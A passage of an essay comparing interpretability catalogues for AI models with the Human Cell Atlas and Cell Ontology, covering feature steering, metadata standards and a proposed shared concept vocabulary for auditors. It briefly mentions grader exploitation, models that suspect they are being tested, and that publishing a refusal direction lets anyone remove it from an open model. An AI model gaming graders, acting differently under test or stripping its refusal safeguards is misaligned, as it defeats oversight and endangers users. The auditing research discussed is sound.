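Steering changes a feature's strength instead of removing it. In the AIDO.Cell project, the steered activation was

$$x' = b + \sum_i \alpha_i z_i d_i + e(x)$$

where $\alpha_i$ multiplies the strength of feature $i$ and $e(x)$ is the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. With every $\alpha_i$ at 1, the activation stays as it was. Adding $e(x)$ back means that the SAE's errors don't contribute to the result.

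In *Steering single features* (2026), doubling a feature labelled "B-cell identity" raised the predicted activity of B-cell genes, as the label suggests. But multiplying a feature labelled "viral defence" by five lowered the activity of antiviral genes, and reversing its sign raised it. The viral-defence label correctly identified the genes involved but not the direction of the effect. Such large changes may also push the model's activations outside their normal range.

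A harder test was to turn one kind of T cell, CD4, into another, CD8. In *Steering cell identity* (2026), an optimiser adjusted many features at once to bring each CD4 cell's activation closer to the CD8 average. It succeeded for 81% of cells, mostly by small amounts. This is weak evidence of a changed identity, because the optimiser was set up to improve that same measure. The two genes that best define CD8 cells, *CD8A* and *CD8B*, barely changed. Yanovsky (2026), in *Dissecting AIDO.Cell*, optimised the predicted gene activity instead and got an almost unrelated combination of features.

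Steering can also test whether a model has learned which gene controls which. *Probing regulatory logic* (2026) tried this with *TBX21*, a transcription factor that controls several immune genes. If the model had learned this relationship, changing a shared feature at *TBX21* should affect the target genes more than changing it at a target affects *TBX21*. The effects were about equal in both directions. This agrees with Kendiukhov's results, but the test covers only one factor and three targets.

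Other studies found steering useful without settling whether the models encode how genes control one another. Schuster (2025), in *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, first tested SAEs on simulated data with known causes, then used features of pretrained models to steer biological processes. Intervening on technical features in scGPT, scFoundation and Geneformer reduced unwanted technical effects while preserving the main biological signal.

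### What each result can support

The table sets out how far each kind of evidence goes. The grading is an inference from these studies.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The feature matches a known label | It carries information related to the label | A technical cause, and whether the model uses it |
| The match holds on new data | The pattern isn't peculiar to one dataset | Whether the model uses it |
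| Changing the input changes the feature | What switches the feature on | What later layers do with it |
| Removing the feature changes the output | The model relies on it for that output | Whether the name is right |
| Strengthening the feature changes the output | Its direction can influence the model | Whether it does so at ordinary strengths |
| Effects in the model match effects in cells | The model has captured some real regulation | Whether this holds for other genes and cells |

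Removal and steering experiments both need a control that makes an equally large change in a random direction, as in the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Without one, the result may show only that the model is sensitive to changes of that size.

The last row has no close counterpart for most concepts in a language model, but an auditor may not need one. A biologist who uses Geneformer to learn about cells has little use for links in the model that don't exist in cells. Someone auditing a chatbot wants to know what it will do, including when it is wrong about the world, so a reliable account of the causes inside the model is enough. A label is a poor substitute for an intervention in such an audit. For example, the name of Chanin and colleagues' feature for "short" was accurate but didn't show that the feature also stood for the letter S.

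## Who maintains a shared catalogue and by what rules

If one team finds that removing a feature changes a model's answers, another team can build on the result only if it knows which feature was removed and how the first team obtained it. Cell biologists had a similar problem once many laboratories were naming clusters independently. They now have a public vocabulary, a list of facts that must accompany every dataset, and people whose job is to maintain both.

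### How the Human Cell Atlas is run

Aviv Regev and Sarah Teichmann founded the Human Cell Atlas in 2016. It has about 4,000 members in more than 100 countries, according to the Wellcome Sanger Institute's *Human Cell Atlas* page. Members work in 18 biological networks, most of which cover an organ or body system, such as the lung or the immune system. The networks' atlases will together form the first draft of the whole atlas, V1.0.

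The draft seems close to completion but does not appear to be out yet. Holger Heyn, one of the project's leaders, said in *Human Cell Atlas at 10* (LeMieux, 2026) that all 18 networks will have published or submitted their atlases in 2026, though a submitted atlas may still be waiting for review. The Human Cell Atlas plans to begin its next phase, HCA 2.0, at a meeting in June 2027. Heyn expects this phase to add, over five years, maps of where cells sit in tissue, a wider range of donors, and diseased tissue.

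An Organising Committee of about 30 volunteer scientists oversees the Human Cell Atlas' scientific mission. Two non-profit organisations manage the project's finances and compliance with data protection law, according to its *Legal Entities* page. The *HCA Data Portal Page checklist* (2025) requires the committee to approve an atlas before it appears on the project's data portal. A smaller group drafts the standards for data and metadata (the facts recorded about each dataset). The committee must also approve these, according to the project's *Working Groups* page.

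The Human Cell Atlas's *Governance* page now lists Regev among the committee's former members, and two new co-chairs took over in 2026. So the project has a way to replace its leaders, which a catalogue run by one research team may lack.

Several funders pay for the work. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic organisation, was an early supporter, according to CZ Biohub. It also built CELLxGENE, a large public database of single-cell datasets. Hemberg et al. (2025) point out that large organisations or projects usually back a cell atlas because somebody has to sustain and update it.

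### What a laboratory has to submit

Contributors send their data to three places, according to the Human Cell Atlas' page *Submitting FASTQs and Tier 2 metadata to the HCA Data Repository*. The table of RNA counts goes to CELLxGENE with basic (Tier 1) metadata. The raw sequencing files go to the project's own repository with more detailed (Tier 2) metadata, such as lung function for lung samples or diet for gut samples. The cells' names go to the Cell Annotation Platform.

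The Human Cell Atlas gives two reasons for separating the tiers. Tier 2 facts can take longer to collect, and the teams pooling the data shouldn't have to wait for them. Many of these facts could also identify a donor, so they are available only through secure access, as an exception to the atlas's open data.

The Human Cell Atlas's *Tier 1 Metadata* page lists the basic fields, many of which come from CELLxGENE's schema, its rules for the content and format of datasets. Required fields include the tissue, the donor's sex, how the laboratory preserved the sample, whether it sequenced whole cells or only nuclei, and which software matched the reads to genes. An analyst needs most of these to recognise a batch effect. But the batch in which the laboratory prepared the RNA is only "strongly recommended", and the method for breaking up the tissue is required only for fat and gut. The rule on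 breaking up tissue seems too lenient, since the enzymes used can create false clusters.

The Human Cell Atlas' *Cell Annotation Metadata* page requires contributors to give the synonyms, parent type and rationale for each cell-type name, as in the gut atlas. They must also list the marker genes behind the name and say whether a person or an algorithm chose it. If an algorithm chose it, they must give the algorithm's version. The Cell Annotation Platform's *cell annotation metadata terms* page requires this information from anyone who publishes there.

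### How a cell type gets an identifier, and how it can lose one

All three places can use the Cell Ontology, the public hierarchy of cell types. *The Cell Ontology in the age of single-cell omics* (Tan, Puig-Barbe and colleagues, 2025) counts 3,228 terms and nearly as many synonyms. Each term has a permanent identifier, such as CL:0002063 for the pulmonary alveolar type 2 cell, which makes the fluid that keeps the lung's air sacs open. Someone who searches CELLxGENE for the synonym "type II pneumocyte" will find the same cells. A term can have several parents, and this one is classed as both an alveolar cell and a cuboidal cell.

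Laboratories often need a name that the ontology doesn't have yet. Cellular Semantics' *Slot*, a page in the annotation format's documentation, gives the example of a "relay interneuron". Until the ontology adds that term, the laboratory must keep its own label and link it to the closest broader term, "interneuron". It can also request a new term, using a form that Tan and colleagues describe. The submitter enters a preferred name, synonyms, a definition with references, the part of the body, and their researcher ID for credit.

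Editors then discuss the request in public on GitHub, a website for managing shared files. A user can write an instruction such as "rename CL:0002075 to 'brush cell of tracheobronchial tree'", and software will prepare the change for review. Software also checks for contradictions. An earlier version of the catalogue listed taste receptor cells as part of the tongue, which is wrong for insects because they taste without one. Editors now record which groups of animals a term applies to, so that software can catch such errors. New releases come out about once a month, up from once or twice a year.

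Some disputes are about where a term belongs. The ontology used to class endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, as a kind of epithelial cell. Tan and colleagues call this defensible, but most biologists treat the two as separate, so the editors changed the classification. Software then reclassified more than 40 cell types.

Merging entries usually requires a meeting. At a jamboree on the breast atlas, researchers agreed on single names for clusters that earlier studies had named differently. If two terms in the ontology turn out to mean the same thing, the convention for ontologies of this kind is to mark one as obsolete rather than delete it, point to its replacement, and never reuse its identifier. A dataset from ten years ago can then still be read correctly.

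Even small changes to a shared vocabulary can cause trouble for the databases that use it. In March 2025, CELLxGENE was planning a new version of its schema when an outside vocabulary added the word "ancestry" to some of its labels, such as "European ancestry". CELLxGENE couldn't adopt the new labels until it had resolved conflicts with its existing data. Like many databases, it pins each version of its schema to a particular release of the vocabulary, which delays updates but prevents labels from changing without warning.

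### Names for brain cells

Brain cells are harder to name because many types are known only as clusters. The name "L4 IT" originally described cells in layer 4 of the cortex whose connections stay within the forebrain. Researchers later applied it to similar clusters in other regions, including some that have no layer 4. The name fits the cells' gene activity but misleads anyone who takes it literally, much like the label "starts with S" on the feature that did not activate for "short".

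One proposal was to call such cells "L4 IT-like", but Tan and colleagues object that this does not match how people use the names. When an atlas's names are unclear, the Cell Ontology keeps them as synonyms and adds a longer official name, which often includes marker genes. A type defined by gene activity gets a term only if it appears in an atlas pooled from several sources or in several independent atlases. The ontology's editors also want researchers to agree on the reference dataset, and they prefer types with evidence beyond RNA. Each term links to a fixed version of the data and records how well its markers identify the cells.

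These rules work only if the reference is reasonably stable. Tan and colleagues consider a reference unsuitable if it changes quickly and radically without a clear way to translate old entries into new ones. Atlas builders therefore number their releases. Tabula Sapiens, a smaller atlas, grew from 15 donors to 24 between versions, and each version has its own paper for users to cite.

### Whose cells are in the atlas

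Good naming rules don't make up for samples that nobody collected. For *Are different populations fairly represented in single-cell omic atlases?* (July 2026), Yang, Saravanan and colleagues checked 10,125 samples from the Human Cell Atlas and found no record of ancestry for 69.9% of them. Of the other 3,043 samples, 56.5% came from Europeans, who make up 9.4% of the world's population, and 21.1% came from Asians, who make up 59.4%.

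With so much missing, the true shares could be very different. Yang and colleagues therefore calculated the most extreme possibilities. If $n$ samples come from a group, $m$ have no label and $N$ is the total, the group's true share $p$ must satisfy

$$\frac{n}{N} \le p \le \frac{n+m}{N}$$

For Europeans, $n$ is about 1,719 and $m$ is 7,082, so the share lies between 17% and 87%. Even the lowest figure is above 9.4%, so missing records can't account for the excess. The same calculation for Asians gives a range from about 6% to 76%. Asians are probably underrepresented, but this method can't prove it because the range includes 59.4%.

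The comparison also relies on reported ancestry rather than genetic data, and its broad categories, such as "Asian", hide a great deal of variety. No one has definitively shown that some populations have cell types that others lack. The bigger risk is probably that an atlas misrepresents how active certain genes usually are, or misses some cell states. AI models trained on the atlas may then reproduce these errors, though Mount Sinai's *Single-Cell Atlases of the Human Body May Not Fairly Represent Global Populations* (2026) says the team has not yet tested whether such models perform worse for some groups.

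Tier 1 requires the version of the gene annotations but has no field for ancestry. Ancestry can help identify a donor, which is a reason to keep it behind secure access, but contributors can easily forget a field that they can leave for later.

### Which texts are in a dictionary

By inference, the counterpart for AI models is the text that researchers run through them. Suppose a concept appears once in 100,000 tokens of Korean and never in other languages. If Korean makes up 0.5% of the text, the concept appears once in 20 million tokens overall. Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet found that capturing rarer concepts takes dictionaries with more active features. By the study's rule, a dictionary with 12 million active features would still more likely than not lack this concept. A dictionary trained only on Korean would have about an even chance of including it with 100,000 active features.

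This example is rather pessimistic, because many features respond to the same concept in several languages. But a collection of web pages also contains few examples of the model refusing a request, using a tool or working through a long task, the situations that most concern an auditor. The SAE that had no feature for exploiting a grader was trained only on ordinary text.

A useful Tier 1 for dictionaries would therefore give the share of text in each language and on each subject, how much of it the model wrote itself, and what the model was doing at the time. "Unknown" should be allowed as an answer, because others can then at least calculate bounds like those for ancestry. Biologists have to find donors to fill gaps in an atlas, but interpretability researchers can generate another million tokens of Korean conversation in an afternoon.

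### What interpretability researchers already share

Interpretability researchers share a lot of material but have few common rules. Neuronpedia, SAEBench and Goodfire's neuron atlas are public. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 provides dictionaries for Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and Qwen-Scope does something similar for Alibaba's Qwen models. SAELens, an open software library, lets researchers train SAEs and load other people's. Ayonrinde and Lindsey released the code and fitted lenses for their improved version of the J-lens, and put a demonstration for Qwen3.6-27B on Neuronpedia.

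Neuronpedia gives each feature an address made up of its model, its layer and dictionary, and its number, so "feature 8970" of a named dictionary refers to the same direction for every reader. But like "cluster 12" in a particular cell dataset, the address doesn't show which features elsewhere represent the same concept. The Cell Ontology's identifiers provide that link for cell types across datasets.

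Metadata is also patchy. SAELens stores a configuration file with each dictionary, including the model's name, the layer, the width and the training text. There doesn't seem to be a standard place for the number of seeds, how often each feature reappeared, or the result of an intervention. Hosting sites keep file histories, so authors can cite an exact version, but no common rule requires it. Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe their new lens as a drop-in replacement for the old one. This is convenient for users, but the two lenses can give different readings, so contributors would have to record which one they used for each catalogue entry.

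Nobody seems to have proposed a common vocabulary for the concepts inside AI models, with permanent identifiers and people to maintain it. Existing resources such as WordNet could provide a start. WordNet groups English words into numbered sets of synonyms and arranges many of them from broad to narrow. It would cover "court" and "dog" well but not "suspects that this is a test", so someone would have to add most of the concepts that matter for safety.

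### A sample record

The Cell Ontology leaves out most marker genes because whether a gene works as a marker depends on context, as with *KIT* for mast cells. Other databases store the markers with their species and tissue, and link them to the ontology's identifiers. A concept catalogue could similarly keep one short record for each concept and link it to separate evidence for each model.

Here is an invented example for a concept, followed by one piece of evidence. None of the names or numbers are real.

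| Concept record | |
|---|---|
| Identifier | CC:0000417 |
| Name | Court ruling |
| Definition | A decision that a court or judge makes in a legal case |
| Parent entry | CC:0000102, decision by someone in authority |
| Near misses | An arrest, a new law |
| Version | 1.1 (earlier name: "legal judgment") |

| Evidence record | |
|---|---|
| Model and checkpoint | Example-8B, chat version, weights of 3 March 2026 |
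| Layer | Residual stream, layer 16 |
| Method and width | Nested SAE, 65,536 features, 64 active per token |
| Feature | 20,311 |
| Text source | 500 million tokens: 78% English web pages, 15% code, 5% chats, 2% other languages |
| Seeds | 11 (the original and 10 reruns) |
| Reappearance rate | 9 of 10 reruns, cosine similarity of at least 0.7 |
| Description | "Rulings by courts, mostly in news reports" |
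| Held-out score | AUC of 0.88, 0.84 and 0.91 on three new draws, 0.71 against near misses |
| Intervention result | Removing it lowers the score for "court" as the next word by 1.2, and an equally large random change lowers it by 0.1 |
| Match to the concept | Close, but untested outside English |
| Version | 1.0 |

With 9 matches in 10 reruns, the feature's true reappearance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 98%. That is enough to rule out that the feature almost never comes back, but not to show that it is stable by Gerasimov and colleagues' standard. Showing that would take many more reruns, which few teams could afford for a large model.

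The AUC of 0.71 against near misses means that the description often fails to separate court rulings from arrests and new laws, even though it does well on ordinary text. A user who needs an exact count of court rulings should probably look for a better feature.

Suppose another laboratory runs Korean court reports through the same model and the feature does not activate. The laboratory should add this result to the evidence record and change the match to "English only". The concept record can stay as it is, because a court ruling in Korean is still a court ruling. Putting the language in the definition would repeat the mistake about taste receptor cells and the tongue. If a later study showed that the concept was badly defined, the editors could mark it obsolete and point to its replacements.

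An empty field also needs a clear meaning. Suppose researchers have found a concept in 30 of 100 models, looked for it without success in 20, and never tested the other 50. If the tests were right, between 30% and 80% of the models have the concept. If the catalogue recorded only successes, readers couldn't tell the 20 models where the search failed from the 50 that were never tested.

This design risks forcing a model's features into human categories, much as label transfer can assign cells of a new type to an old one. Biologists have a separate Provisional Cell Ontology for cell types known so far mainly as clusters in a reference dataset. A concept catalogue could likewise give provisional identifiers to features that are stable and affect the model but have no good name in English.

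### Closed models and short-lived ones

The models that most people use are the hardest to include because they are closed. Only the developer can record the activations of a closed model, so outsiders can't train an SAE on it or check someone else's. Companies publish some findings about their own models, as Anthropic did for Claude 3 Sonnet, but other researchers have to take these largely on trust.

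The Human Cell Atlas's secure tier suggests a compromise. A company could publish the concept, the method and the scores, and let approved auditors see the directions and activations. The incentives are worse than in biology, though, because a company could leave out an embarrassing entry, whereas the donors protected by secure access have no say in which results get published. Registering each test before running it, as medical researchers do with clinical trials, would make omissions easier to notice.

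Companies also have legitimate reasons for caution. Competitors could learn something about the training data from a detailed list of features. In an open model, anyone who knows the direction for refusing harmful requests can remove it, so publishing a precise entry may make misuse easier. Secure access deals with this fairly well, because the public record would still list the concept and how well researchers had tested it.

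A catalogue of a model's concepts can also go out of date quickly. Human anatomy hardly changes, so a lung sample from 2016 is still useful, but companies often replace a model within months. If a model is in service for six months and testing its catalogue takes the first four, the finished catalogue is current for only two. Researchers can keep studying open models after that, and they still learn a great deal from GPT-2, but an auditor cares mostly about the model people are using today.

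Chatbots would make poor references by the standard that Tan and colleagues set for reference data, unless researchers could translate entries from one version to the next. The shared dictionary of Ognev and colleagues is an encouraging sign that they can, but it covered only small models, and some concepts in a new model may have no earlier entry. If a catalogue keeps concepts separate from evidence, the definitions and tests remain when a model is replaced, and researchers have to repeat only the measurements.

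### Whether a consortium is worth its cost

Large atlas projects take many people many years. HuBMAP, the American programme behind the Human Reference Atlas, took eight years and involved more than 600 members at over 60 institutions, according to Harvard Medical School's *Most Comprehensive Atlas of Healthy Human Tissue Launched To Help Understand Disease* (2026). Interpretability may not need an effort on this scale.

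Biologists had to work together partly because no laboratory can collect every organ from enough people, whereas a single AI company can run all the text it wants through its own model. Automatic descriptions take little work to produce, and tools such as the verbalizer can supply them on request, so making a new list for every model may take less work than maintaining an old one. A committee could also settle on a standard too early. Researchers still disagree about whether to catalogue neurons, features or whole shapes, and a schema designed around SAEs in 2024 might already look dated.

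These are good arguments against a large organisation that produces dictionaries, but weaker ones against a shared vocabulary. If each model gets a new list, no one can tell from the lists whether "suspects a test" means the same in this year's model as it did in last year's. Somebody has to write down each label's definition and the test for applying it, and keep both fixed. Descriptions that take little effort to produce don't help with that, and they make it easier to end up with millions of labels that no one can compare.

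The vocabulary is also the cheaper part. Language models can draft the definitions, as they already do for cells. Editors of the Cell Ontology have reviewed 607 model-written descriptions that experts had already checked, and accepted 434 of them. A handful of editors could probably maintain a few hundred concepts that auditors care about, using a record format like the one above and a rule against reusing identifiers. If developers and outside auditors started citing those identifiers in their reports on new models, the case for paying for something larger would be much stronger.
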